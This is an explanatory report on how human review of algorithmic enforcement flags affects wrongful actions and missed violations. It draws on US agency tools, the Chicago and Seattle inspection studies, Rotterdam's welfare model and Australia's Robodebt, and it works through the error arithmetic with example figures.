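# Human review of AI-flagged enforcement cases: wrongful actions and missed violations

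## How does an AI flag become an enforcement case?

Regulatory enforcement means detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws that a public agency administers. Securities regulators, tax offices, environmental inspectorates and the bodies that pay health-care claims all do this. They cannot examine everyone they oversee, and many now use software to pick out likely offenders. A *flag* is the software output that marks a person, firm or transaction for a suspected violation. Agencies commonly say that each flagged case gets *human review*, in which an official examines the case before the agency acts and may dismiss it. The question is how much this review protects people who broke no rule, and whether it helps catch offenders the software missed.

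Much of the public record on American practice comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues' *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020) summarised their study for ACUS, which found that 45% of the 142 federal agencies examined had experimented with AI or related machine learning. The full study, ACUS's *Government by Algorithm* (2020), found some of the most substantial uses in enforcement. In December 2024 ACUS adopted a recommendation, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024). Karanicolas's *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), based on a year of research and consultation with experts, provided the background for it. The tools attract agencies because, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*,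 an essay by an ACUS research official, they raise enforcement capacity, usually without a matching rise in cost.

US agencies have used or tested AI to find possible violations in several fields. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has one machine-learning tool that picks out suspicious company filings and another that searches for insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked with the University of Chicago on a trial tool for choosing which sites to inspect for breaches of the main hazardous-waste law. Karanicolas, relying on the EPA's own inventory, reports a 47% improvement in detecting violations but gives no starting rate, so it is unclear how often inspectors still found nothing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Internal Revenue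 Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, had 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. The 2020 ACUS study describes a machine-learning tool that the agency that runs Medicare engaged contractors to help build. The tool analyses past and incoming claims and gives fraud investigators leads on particular providers.

Not all flags come from machine learning. The ACUS recommendation defines an algorithmic tool as a computer-based process that applies rules, or inferences drawn from data, to make or support decisions. Some of the best-documented failures involved a fixed rule written in advance or a data match, in which software compares two sets of records and reports where they disagree. The reviewer's task is much the same for all of these tools, and so is the way to calculate errors.

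### The stages of a case

Suppose an imaginary regulator oversees 100,000 firms, including a metal-plating firm. Long before anyone suspects the firm of a violation, the regulator has its filings, the results of past inspections and perhaps complaints from neighbours. The SEC's filings tool, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA), starts with the financial statements of more than 7,000 companies and condenses them into a dashboard of about 200 metrics.

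The next step is scoring. CIRA's learning component is a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The SEC trained it on past filings, with earnings restatements and earlier enforcement actions as indicators of misconduct. The score measures how closely a firm resembles firms that got into trouble before, so it falls short of evidence about what the firm did. The SEC's insider-trading tool, ATLAS, is not trained on examples of misconduct. Its model learns the habits of traders who lost money, and the agency then applies it to traders who made money, assuming that the two groups should behave alike over time. Profitable traders who do not fit the pattern are flagged as suspicious.

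The agency then needs a *threshold*, the risk score above which the tool flags a case. The data don't determine where to set it. A lower threshold catches more violators but also flags more innocent firms. Staffing matters too, because a flag is of little use if nobody can follow it up. An IRS official told GAO that the agency might not deploy one model for prioritising tax returns because the programme might no longer have the staff to do the audits. A tool can also sort cases into bands. The SEC's Form ADV Fraud Predictor, named after the annual disclosure form that investment advisers file, marks each adviser as high, medium or low priority, and the high-priority group goes to staff.

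If the plating firm's score clears the threshold, the firm is flagged and a reviewer opens its file. The information available to the reviewer varies widely. The Form ADV tool attaches an explanation, including a rough measure of which features counted most. GAO found that in most cases at the IRS, the AI gives a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then reviews it and decides whether to pursue the audit or investigation. The reviewer can drop the matter at this stage, and the firm may never learn that it was under suspicion.

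If the reviewer accepts the flag, the investigation begins, and people outside the agency face the first real burden. Inspectors visit, or auditors ask for the books. In insider-trading work, SEC staff send brokers a "bluesheet" request, a demand for the complete trading record in a security over a set period. An examiner checks the software's output before any such request goes out because, according to the 2020 ACUS study, the agency does not want to burden brokers without a firm basis.

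If the evidence seems sound, the agency sends the firm notice of the alleged violation. Under the recommendation, the notice would also disclose any tool that gave a meaningful basis for the action. The agency may then impose a penalty, such as a fine, a suspended licence or a demand for repayment. The firm can appeal within the agency or to a court, and Karanicolas notes that appeals may take years.

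In practice, programmes do not always keep these stages separate. An agency may send a demand straight after the review, without an investigation, so the review is the only check before any harm occurs.

### Where people come in

People choose cases, review flagged cases and hear appeals at different points in this sequence. The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to any of these roles, so it helps to distinguish them.

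This report is about reviewers of flagged cases, who start from an AI tool's list and can accept or dismiss what is on it. An official who chooses cases, by contrast, decides where the agency should look and can pursue a firm that no tool has flagged. In the SEC's older insider-trading system, ARTEMIS, an examiner first forms a hypothesis about a stock, and staff then decide which securities and which period to examine. Someone who hears appeals sees only the parties who contested the agency's decision, often after the penalty has harmed them.

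In practice, these jobs overlap. The IRS official who reviews a score also decides whether the audit goes ahead, which is partly a choice about where to assign scarce auditors. A tool can also reduce the chooser's job to the reviewer's. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes an Israeli system, in use since 2024, that checks whether non-profit organisations deserve a certificate of proper management, which more than 23,000 of them need each year. Supervisors now concentrate on the cases that the software flags, and the average response time has fallen from 45 days to one hour. This is a large gain for honest charities, but it presumably also means that applications without a flag get very little human attention. The 2020 ACUS study raised a related concern that enforcement investigators who rely uncritically on a tool may neglect the violations it missed and use less discretion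 over the people it wrongly flagged.

Karanicolas goes further and calls the human in the loop an unsatisfactory safeguard, because "human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful". People tend to defer to automated recommendations, and many enforcement questions have no single right answer that a reviewer could use to check the tool. A review thorough enough to be meaningful might also take as long as deciding the case without the tool, so the tool would save no time. Karanicolas draws these points from other scholars and did not measure reviewers himself. He wrote the report for ACUS, but it carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Conference's views. The ACUS recommendation is milder and lists, among the risks, that staff may give AI systems too much authority over decisions. The general claim is therefore plausible and has some official backing, but it would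 take evidence from a given programme to show how often it holds there.

### Counting the errors

Go back to the 100,000 firms and suppose that 2,000 of them are in violation. The *base rate*, the share of the whole population that is in violation, is then 2%. Two figures describe how well the regulator's tool performs. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of actual violations that the tool catches; let it be 70%. *Specificity* is the share of compliant parties that the tool correctly leaves alone; let it be 95%. Most people would call that a fairly accurate tool. The results look like this:

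| | In violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 4,900 | 6,300 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 93,100 | 93,700 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,300 flagged firms, 1,400 (about 22%) are violators, and the other 4,900 did nothing wrong. The share of flagged cases that are actual violations is the tool's *precision*, which agencies often call the hit rate.

That surprises people who hear "95%" and expect 95% of the flags to be right. But specificity is a share of compliant firms, and there are 49 compliant firms for every violator. Five per cent of a very large group (98,000) comes to more than 70 per cent of a small one (2,000). Written out, with *b* for the base rate:

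precision = (sensitivity × *b*) ÷ [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

For the example this is 0.014 ÷ (0.014 + 0.049), or 0.22. Keep the tool exactly as it is and change only the number of violators, and precision moves a long way:

| Firms in violation | Violators flagged | Compliant firms flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (0.5%) | 350 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,400 | 4,900 | 22% |
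| 10,000 (10%) | 7,000 | 4,500 | 61% |
| 20,000 (20%) | 14,000 | 4,000 | 78% |

With this tool, most flags are false unless more than about 6.7% of firms are in violation, however carefully the agency built the model. An agency therefore cannot assume that a hit rate from one setting will hold in another. A tool that does well in an industry with many violators will produce mostly false flags in one with few, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

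When violations are rare, precision depends mostly on the error rate among compliant firms. If the tool caught all 2,000 violators, with specificity still at 95%, precision would rise only to 29%. Raising specificity to 99%, with sensitivity still at 70%, would cut the number of compliant firms on the list from 4,900 to 980 and raise precision to 59%.

Overall accuracy, the figure a vendor might quote, doesn't show any of this. The tool classifies 94.5% of firms correctly, which is lower than the 98% that a tool would score if it never flagged any firm.

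The tool is still useful for choosing which firms to investigate. If the regulator had picked 6,300 firms at random, it would have expected to find 126 violators, compared with the 1,400 on the tool's list. A flag raises the chance that a firm is in violation from 2% to 22%, but that is still weak grounds for punishing it.

A *false flag* is a flag on someone who broke no rule, and the example has 4,900 of them. A *wrongful action* is a penalty, suspension or demand that an agency imposes on someone who broke no rule. At this stage the regulator has taken no wrongful actions, because nobody has yet acted on a flag. How many of the 4,900 false flags lead to wrongful actions depends on the reviewer and the steps that follow.

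A false flag can still be expensive for the person under it. Tax audits show how. An audit that closes with no adjustment to the tax bill is a "no-change" audit, and the taxpayer has spent time, and often an accountant's fees, to arrive where they started. TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026) notes that the traditional selection criteria of the IRS's large-business division, which predate its AI model, led to a high no-change rate. Newer methods have not made the problem go away. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, audited the agency's AI models for selecting returns and, as the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reported, found that a high percentage of the resulting examinations ended with no change. In those cases the people in the process did avoid a wrongful action. They avoided it by way of a full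 audit. (A no-change result is also imperfect proof of innocence, since an auditor can overlook things.)

The remaining error is the *missed violation*, which leads to no action because the tool never flagged it or a reviewer dismissed the flag. The example already has 600 missed violations that the tool never flagged, so no reviewer will see them. A real agency would not know this number. The table can list it only because the example starts with a known number of violators.

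Precision is the easiest of these measures to observe, because the agency follows up its flags and sees what it finds. SEC technologists did roughly this in one regional office, where they worked with staff to see how often examinations confirmed a problem that the Form ADV tool had flagged. Sensitivity is harder to measure because, as the 2020 ACUS study notes, nobody can comprehensively identify the violations an agency missed. The study also reports that when the SEC tested ATLAS on old cases, the models picked out all or nearly all proven instances of past insider trading. That result does not establish a sensitivity close to 100%, because the test left out insider trading that was never proved.

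## Why do enforcement tools flag people who broke no rule?

The imaginary regulator's tool flagged 4,900 firms that had done nothing wrong. The error rate in that example was an assumption, but false flags in real tools have causes. Some arise because the tool relies on tendencies. If firms that file late break the waste rules more often than other firms do, late filing is a sound reason to look at a firm, but it will also point to many firms that file late for innocent reasons, such as a slow bookkeeper. Other false flags come from a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between a feature and recorded violations that does not reflect a real link with violating. Extra scrutiny of late filers helps the regulator find more violators, but scrutiny based on a spurious link burdens a group of people every time the tool runs without helping the regulator find violators.

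The definition covers only "recorded" violations because a tool has only what earlier officials wrote down. Suppose two districts have 1,000 firms each, with 50 violators in each. Inspectors have visited 400 firms in the first district, which is near their office, and 100 in the second. If they picked firms at random within each district, they would record about 20 violations in the first and 5 in the second. A tool that counts every unvisited firm as clean would then rate the first district four times as risky. Training the tool only on visited firms would fix this (20 in 400 and 5 in 100 are both 5%), but only if the visits were random, and they rarely are. Inspectors go where neighbours complain or a colleague has a hunch, so the firms with a known outcome differ from the rest, a problem known as selective labels. Karanicolas makes a related point, calling AI "fundamentally regressive"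 because it has to rely on historical data to model a problem.

### Strict and lenient inspectors in Chicago

Chicago's health department began using a machine-learning model in 2015 to schedule routine restaurant inspections, and the city published the code and the data. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) is the first independent analysis of the model. The model estimates the chance that an inspector will cite a restaurant for at least one of 14 critical violations, which are immediate health hazards such as food at the wrong temperature. The city trained it on 17,075 inspections from 2011 to 2014, of which 14.1% led to such a citation, and tested it on 1,637 later ones. The city left out visits prompted by complaints because researchers elsewhere had found that residents were more likely to report food poisoning from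 restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

In a simulation on the test data, the model's schedule reached restaurants with critical violations about seven days earlier on average than the real schedule had. The model's scores affect only the order of visits, and every restaurant still gets inspected, so the closest thing to a false flag here is a clean restaurant placed near the front of the queue. An official weighs the scores against other knowledge before setting the schedule.

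The model is a logistic regression. Each feature adds a fixed amount to a total, which the model converts into a probability. Adding *c* to the total multiplies the odds of a violation by *e*<sup>*c*</sup>. Ten of the 16 features describe the restaurant and its surroundings, including its last inspection result, its licences and nearby burglaries. The other six record which group of inspectors was involved. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups with colour names to protect their identities, and these groups mattered more than any other feature in the model.

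The "purple" inspectors cited critical violations in about 41% of their visits, and the "brown" inspectors did so in about 2%. The purple inspectors might have been covering dirtier restaurants, or they might have been stricter. Kannan and colleagues could not tell which. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) largely settled this in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* by looking at restaurants that more than one group had inspected. The last column below gives the citation rates for those restaurants alone.

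| Inspector group | Inspections in training data | Share with a critical violation | Model multiplies the odds by | Share at restaurants another group also inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 4.7 | 40.2% |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 2.6 | 25.2% |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 1.2 | 15.1% |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 0.78 | 9.2% |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 0.50 | 6.7% |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 2.5% |

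The gap hardly changes. When a brown inspector and then a purple one visited the same restaurant, often only the purple one found a critical violation, and the reverse was much rarer. So the difference comes mainly from the inspectors. Singh and colleagues point out that inspectors have discretion, and some may prefer to help an owner fix a problem on the spot without writing it up, so the difference doesn't prove that brown inspectors were careless.

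The inspector's group could outweigh the results of a restaurant's last inspection. By the model's coefficients, a restaurant with a purple inspector and a clean last inspection had about eight times higher odds of a violation than an otherwise identical restaurant with a brown inspector and both a serious and a critical violation on its last visit. Kannan and colleagues describe the feature as the group that made the previous inspection, and Singh and colleagues describe it as the group making the visit in question, but a restaurant chooses neither. In the test data, the model put all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of them for a critical violation and found no critical violation at the other 56.

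Purple inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city and made no visits in three of its nine regions. When Singh and colleagues applied the model's schedule across 16 separate 60-day periods, critical violations in two regions were found at least ten days later than the schedule's average. The model was good at predicting what inspectors would write down, so part of its seven-day gain may not be real. Results after 2015 don't settle whether it is. If the model were catching hazards sooner, complaint visits should have found fewer of them, but Kannan and colleagues found that citation rates rose for both routine and complaint visits. City staff attributed the rise to other reforms in the inspection programme.

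### An unrepresentative test in Seattle

A tool can also look better than it is because its designers tested it on unusual cases. The best-documented example comes from research rather than an agency's programme, though health departments in several American cities tried similar ideas. In *Where Not to Eat?*, Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2013) matched about 13,000 Seattle restaurant inspections with 152,000 Yelp reviews. They trained a classifier to tell serious offenders from restaurants with no violations. It was right 82.68% of the time using only the words of the reviews, compared with 72% using a restaurant's inspection history. This suggested that health departments could use reviews to target their inspections better.

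Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, obtained the original code and found that the result rested on 612 inspections. These were the 306 with more than 50 penalty points, about 2.3% of the data, and 306 with none. The test left out everything in between, 63% of the inspections, so the classifier was never tested on an ordinary, slightly flawed restaurant. Altenburger and Ho compare this to predicting students' grades from only straight-A students and drop-outs.

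The choice of clean restaurants had a less obvious fault. The original team took them in file order, and the file listed restaurants by identity and cuisine, so the same places came up repeatedly. Repeat inspections of the same establishment made up 72% of these cases, compared with about 12% expected from a random draw. A classifier trained on them can do well by recognising individual restaurants. If one clean café appears several times, the classifier may start to treat the word "café" as evidence of a clean kitchen.

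Altenburger and Ho then drew the clean restaurants at random and changed nothing else. Accuracy from the review text fell to 69%, just below the 71% from inspection history. On the full data, they used class-averaged accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a coin toss. It was 62% for review text and 67% for inspection history. Because serious offenders made up only 2.3% of inspections, a tool that was right 62% of the time about both kinds of restaurant would be correct in fewer than four of every hundred flags. Even at the original 83%, only about ten of every hundred would be correct.

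Adding the Yelp data to what the health department already knew very slightly worsened predictions of the full penalty score from the 12,613 routine inspections.

The word lists in the original study give some idea of what the classifier relied on. "Gross" and "sticky" were associated with violations, but so were "student", "door" (as in a queue out of the door) and cuisine labels such as Vietnamese, Thai and Mexican, though American and pizza were on the same list. "Husband", "date" and "pretentious" were associated with a clean kitchen. Few of the other words have any plausible connection with food hygiene. They may be more closely related to who eats at a restaurant and what dinner costs.

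However, newer research on New York restaurants by Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas, described in INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), found that reviews do carry information about problems customers experience directly, such as pests, spoiled food and food at the wrong temperature. They carry little about the many sanitation problems that diners can't see. This is roughly what one would expect if the correlation is reliable only for violations that diners can notice. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) proposes combining past inspection records with signals from consumer reviews. Any such scheme needs to be tested on the whole range of restaurants and compared with using inspection history alone.

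### Features that stand in for something else

Kannan and colleagues recommended that Chicago stop using the inspector groups as a feature in the model. Singh and colleagues retrained the model without them and found that restaurants with purple inspectors still tended to come first and those with brown inspectors last, though the gap was smaller. The remaining features reproduced part of the pattern, presumably because each group worked in particular parts of the city and the model still had local burglary and sanitation figures. They had more success when they kept the original model but used it only to reorder the visits within each inspector group's own list, so that each restaurant's score was compared only with others in the same group.

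The hidden factor in Chicago was an inspector's habits, but in a welfare programme it may be poverty or nationality. Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which benefit recipients to call in for a check. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained and analysed the model, whose inputs included age, sex, family situation and command of Dutch. None of these is misconduct. Command of Dutch also indicates fairly well whether someone is an immigrant, so a tool that uses it can treat immigrants differently even without a field for nationality.

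A model can treat poor language skills as a risk factor even when they have no link to fraud. For example, two groups of benefit recipients might commit deliberate fraud at the same rate, 2%. In the group that reads the official language poorly, another 4% make innocent mistakes on the forms, compared with 1% in the other group. If the agency's records combine fraud and mistakes, the first group shows a rate of 6% and the second 3%. A model trained on those records will score poor readers as twice the risk. That score correctly reflects how often their forms are wrong, but an agency that reads it as a sign of fraud will wrongly suspect them of committing more of it. A simpler form would help that group more than extra investigations would.

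### Robodebt: a false inference written in as a rule

A tool can flag people who broke no rule without using machine learning. The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, set up to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used a data match and a fixed rule. Software compared the tax office's record of a person's annual income with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the two differed and the agency had no detailed earnings records, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

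Someone might earn A$26,000 from July to December, lose the job, and claim benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the earnings across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$13,000 of undeclared income during the months on benefits. The person appears to owe money, although both the tax record and the fortnightly reports are correct.

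The average is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but people on unemployment benefits very often claim them because their income has just stopped, or comes and goes with casual work. The assumption of steady income therefore failed most often among the people the agency applied it to. Anyone who read the Robodebt rule and knew how casual work pays could have seen this fault, whereas researchers needed data to find the faults in Chicago and Seattle.

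### What can a reviewer see in a single case?

A reviewer can test a flag against the facts. An inspector can put a thermometer in the fridge, and a benefits official can ask for payslips. If the facts show that the person broke no rule, the reviewer dismisses the flag and no wrongful action follows. This works even if the reviewer doesn't know why the tool flagged that person.

However, a reviewer cannot learn from single cases that the pattern behind the flags is false. Someone following up the 99 restaurants that Chicago's model moved to the front would find critical violations at 43 of them, while only about 14 in every 100 inspections in the training data had found one. The tool would look excellent, because each citation is genuine and the 56 clean restaurants look like the ordinary errors of a good tool. Even a thorough reviewer with no automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's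 output without enough independent checking) would come away with more confidence in the tool.

Where a feature has no value at all, the problem is one of numbers. Suppose a tool's designers believe that firms with a certain feature have a violation rate of 20%, when in fact the rate is 14%, the same as for everyone else. A reviewer who handles 50 such files can expect ten violations if the designers are right and seven if they are wrong. Luck alone easily produces a difference of three. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group, with and without the feature, is

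*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. With rates of 20% and 14%, *n* comes to about 610. No single reviewer is likely to keep a tally of 610 files with the feature and 610 without it. Besides, a reviewer sees only flagged files, and those without the feature are there because something else about them looked suspicious, so they make a poor comparison group.

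A large count is still not enough if the outcomes share the tool's fault. Chicago could have counted thousands of results and only confirmed that restaurants with purple inspectors get more citations. Singh and colleagues found the cause only by comparing different inspectors' results at the same restaurant. That comparison is a job for an analyst with access to all the records. Reviewers can help by recording why they dismissed each flag, since 200 flags dismissed with the note "seasonal worker, payslips match" would give the analyst a possible cause to investigate.

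When an agency does not look for the fault itself, outsiders may have to. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had ended with an organisation abandoning the system. They describe a recurring phase of "diagnosis", in which affected people or their advocates collect further evidence about how the system behaves. One example, from Arkansas, concerns care for disabled people rather than enforcement. A new algorithm cut many people's hours of home care, and one recipient wrote to ask the state to return to human assessment. No one in the state could explain the cut, and legal advocates and a state court were needed to end the system, which took about three years. The researchers chose cases that had become public controversies, so we can't use their sample to estimate how often an agency's own staff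 catch a false pattern early.

### A reason to look, or proof?

How much a spurious correlation matters depends on whether the agency uses it as a reason to investigate someone or as proof that the person broke a rule. American administrative law has very different requirements for these two uses.

In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) objects that a machine-learning tool may rely on correlations nobody can explain. Under administrative law, an agency should judge people individually, by criteria it has announced, and be able to show a court a rational connection between its methods and its aims. Bell imagines an algorithm that connects truck drivers' accidents with their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. If an agency took away licences on that basis, he expects that a court would strike the rule down as arbitrary unless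 the agency could show an intuitive or causal link with dangerous driving. Part of his objection would apply even if the correlation were strong, because penalties should depend on what people do, and nobody chooses their genes or family history. The rule would also give drivers who wanted to keep their licences a reason to improve their credit scores but not their driving.

Most penalties also depend on a past event, and a person's resemblance to earlier offenders can't prove that the event happened. Bell compares this to lawsuits over toxic substances, where studies may show that a chemical causes a disease in general without showing that it caused the plaintiff's illness.

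The reply is that a lead needs much less justification than a penalty, and Bell's own account of enforcement supports this. Agencies can't pursue every possible violation, so the law has long given them discretion over whom to investigate. A person who complied faces no penalty, and the law generally doesn't count the burden of being investigated as a harm. On this view, an agency may act on a correlation it can't explain, much as a detective may act on a hunch, as long as any penalty rests on evidence about the case.

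This reply is persuasive about penalties. Applying it would have made a difference in Robodebt, where a mismatch between two sets of records was a good reason to ask someone for payslips, but the government wrongly treated average income as proof of what the person had earned and left the recipient to disprove it. But the reply understates the burden of being investigated. A no-change audit is a burden however the law classifies it, and a spurious correlation leads auditors back to the same sort of taxpayer year after year. An agency that can't explain a correlation should at least be able to show that it holds in a representative sample.

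The reply also depends on the investigation being independent of whatever produced the lead. As Singh and colleagues read the Chicago model, a restaurant's score rose because a strict inspector was due to visit, and that same inspector then decided whether there was a violation. Kannan and colleagues raise a milder concern. Chicago's inspectors did not see the scores, but one who noticed that a restaurant was scheduled early might guess why and inspect it more severely.

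## What can a reviewer of flagged cases change, and what can they not?

Suppose an experienced official at the imaginary regulator reviews each of the 6,300 flagged files and either confirms the flag, so that the agency acts, or dismisses it. We can work out from these two options alone how far review can reduce each kind of error.

### The two formulas

Four shares determine the outcome. The tool flags a share *s* of the violators (its sensitivity) and a share *f* of the compliant firms (1 minus its specificity). The reviewer then confirms a share *r* of the flagged violators and a share *w* of the flagged compliant firms.

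If there are *V* violators, the reviewer receives *s* × *V* of them and confirms *r* × *s* × *V*. Dividing by *V* gives the share of all violators that the agency catches:

process sensitivity = *s* × *r*

The same steps for the compliant firms give the share of them that suffer a wrongful action:

wrongful-action rate = *f* × *w*

A reviewer can't confirm more flags than the tool produced, so *r* and *w* are at most 1. The wrongful-action rate therefore can't be higher than *f*, and a reviewer who dismisses every false flag brings it down to zero. Review also can't raise process sensitivity above *s*, and lowers it whenever the reviewer dismisses a flag on a real violator.

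The proof's two premises are that the tool produces the same list of flags with or without review, and that the agency acts only against parties on that list. The proof does not depend on how the tool works, so it applies to a data match or a fixed rule as much as to machine learning.

In the running example, we assume the reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags and dismisses 80% of the false ones. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

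| Reviewer | Violators caught | Wrongful actions | Missed: never flagged | Missed: flag dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 1,400 | 4,900 | 600 | 0 |
| Confirms 90% of true flags, dismisses 80% of false ones | 1,260 | 980 | 600 | 140 |
| Makes no mistakes | 1,400 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin over each file | 700 | 2,450 | 600 | 700 |

The reviewer in the second row clears 3,920 innocent firms but also 140 violators, which raises missed violations from 600 to 740 and lowers process sensitivity from 70% to 63%. Even the perfect reviewer can't catch the first 600, because the AI didn't flag those cases for review.

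The coin-tosser halves the number of wrongful actions without any skill, so a fall in wrongful actions doesn't show that reviewers can tell violators from compliant firms. Showing that requires comparing *r* with *w*. The flagged list holds 1,400 violators and 4,900 compliant firms, so the odds that a flagged firm is a violator are 2 to 7. Review multiplies those odds by *r* ÷ *w*. For the skilled reviewer, this ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, which raises the odds among confirmed cases to 9 to 7. For the coin-tosser, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 2 to 7.

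Odds of 9 to 7 mean that 56% of the agency's actions are justified. The other 44% (980 out of 2,240) are against firms that broke no rule, even though the reviewer rejected four of every five false flags. The wrongful-action rate is only 1% because it is a share of all 98,000 compliant firms. If an agency publishes only the 1%, a penalized firm cannot tell how likely its penalty is to be a mistake.

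Further checks work the same way. If a second official reviewed the cases the first one confirmed, and did equally well, wrongful actions would fall from 980 to 196 and violators caught from 1,260 to 1,134.

### Two medical tests in series

Doctors often give everyone a cheap test and reserve a better one for people who test positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that if the first test often misses the disease, many people who have it never get the second. A rule that requires both tests to be positive can't be more sensitive than either test alone.

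Accepting more missed cases in return for fewer false positives can still be worthwhile. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) gives the example of a first test with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, followed by a second with 80% and 99%. If the two are independent, together they have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 99.85%. The false-positive rate drops from 15% to 0.15%, but the second test misses a fifth of the infections that the first would have caught. Gass was writing about programmes that treat whole districts for tropical diseases, where false positives can keep a programme running long after it has achieved its aim.

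Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, also looked at giving the second test to people who tested negative on the first. They simulated Covid testing of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, with a rapid test (70% sensitivity, 97% specificity) and a laboratory test (90% sensitivity, 98% specificity).

| | Infections found | Infections missed | False positives | Laboratory tests needed |
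|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test only | 14,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Laboratory test for the positives | 12,600 | 7,400 | 48 | 16,400 |
| Laboratory test for the negatives | 19,400 | 600 | 3,952 | 83,600 |

Human review of flagged cases corresponds to the procedure in the middle row, which nearly eliminates false positives but misses more infections than the rapid test alone. The procedure in the bottom row finds far more infections because the second test goes to people the first one cleared. The regulator's equivalent would be to open the 93,700 unflagged files.

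The middle row becomes more attractive when infections are rare, as violations usually are. With 50 infected people in the 100,000, confirming the positives cut false positives from about 3,000 to 60 and reduced the infections found only from 35 to 32.

The same arithmetic applies when lawyers search a company's electronic records for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Grossman and Cormack's *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) gives an illustrative example in which a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software picks out 80% of those, and human readers recognise 75% of what remains. Multiplying these rates gives an overall recall of 42%, well below that of the weakest stage. Grossman and Cormack say that sellers of such software want clients to consider only the software's recall and ignore what the other stages lose. A regulator would make the same mistake if it quoted its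 tool's 70% recall for a process that catches 63%.

### Why the reviewer's rates must come from flagged cases

The medical calculations multiply rates that researchers measured for each test separately, which works only if the tests err independently. The two formulas for review don't need that assumption, because *r* and *w* are already shares of flagged cases. But these shares are hard to obtain. An agency might instead test its reviewers on a sample of ordinary files because that is easier to arrange, but the results wouldn't be shares of flagged cases.

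Suppose it did so and found that reviewers wrongly accuse only 5% of compliant firms. It would expect 245 wrongful actions from its 4,900 false flags. But these 4,900 firms, unlike ordinary compliant firms, look guilty in the tool's data, and a reviewer who sees the same data is likely to think they are guilty too. If reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of these flags, there will be 980 wrongful actions, four times the number expected.

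Tests that work on similar principles tend to make the same errors, according to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. Multiplying the sensitivities of two tests is justified only if they rely on different biology, such as inspecting tissue by eye and testing it for genetic material, according to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

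The effect can be large. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed 1,309 patients who had taken the same bowel-cancer test twice. The test looks for traces of blood in stool. Each test missed one of the ten patients who had cancer, and it was the same patient both times. One case proves little, but there were more false positives. The second test was wrongly positive for 8.5% of the 1,299 patients without cancer, and for 49% of the 129 among them whom the first test had wrongly flagged. Presumably some of these people were bleeding for another reason, and a second test for blood could hardly tell them apart from cancer patients.

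A review that only repeats the original test is an extreme case, but enforcement can come close to it. An official who checked a Robodebt calculation by dividing the annual income by 26 again would confirm every false flag, whereas asking for payslips would be a different test.

Face recognition provides direct evidence about human reviewers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on false matches from four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs. Nine were false matches, showing different people whom an algorithm had scored as very similar, and three showed the same person. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that passed only the algorithms' looser settings, and 21% of those that passed the strictest setting tested. At that setting, the rate varied almost twofold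 between algorithms of similar accuracy.

The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided, so automation bias can't explain the result. The false matches that survive a strict threshold are harder for people to spot. The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the genuine matches, which would be a large loss of sensitivity in an enforcement process. The percentages won't carry over to real operations, because the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each group, used unusually good photographs and showed three times as many false matches as genuine ones. But the pattern is a reason not to treat a reviewer's error rate as a fixed personal trait.

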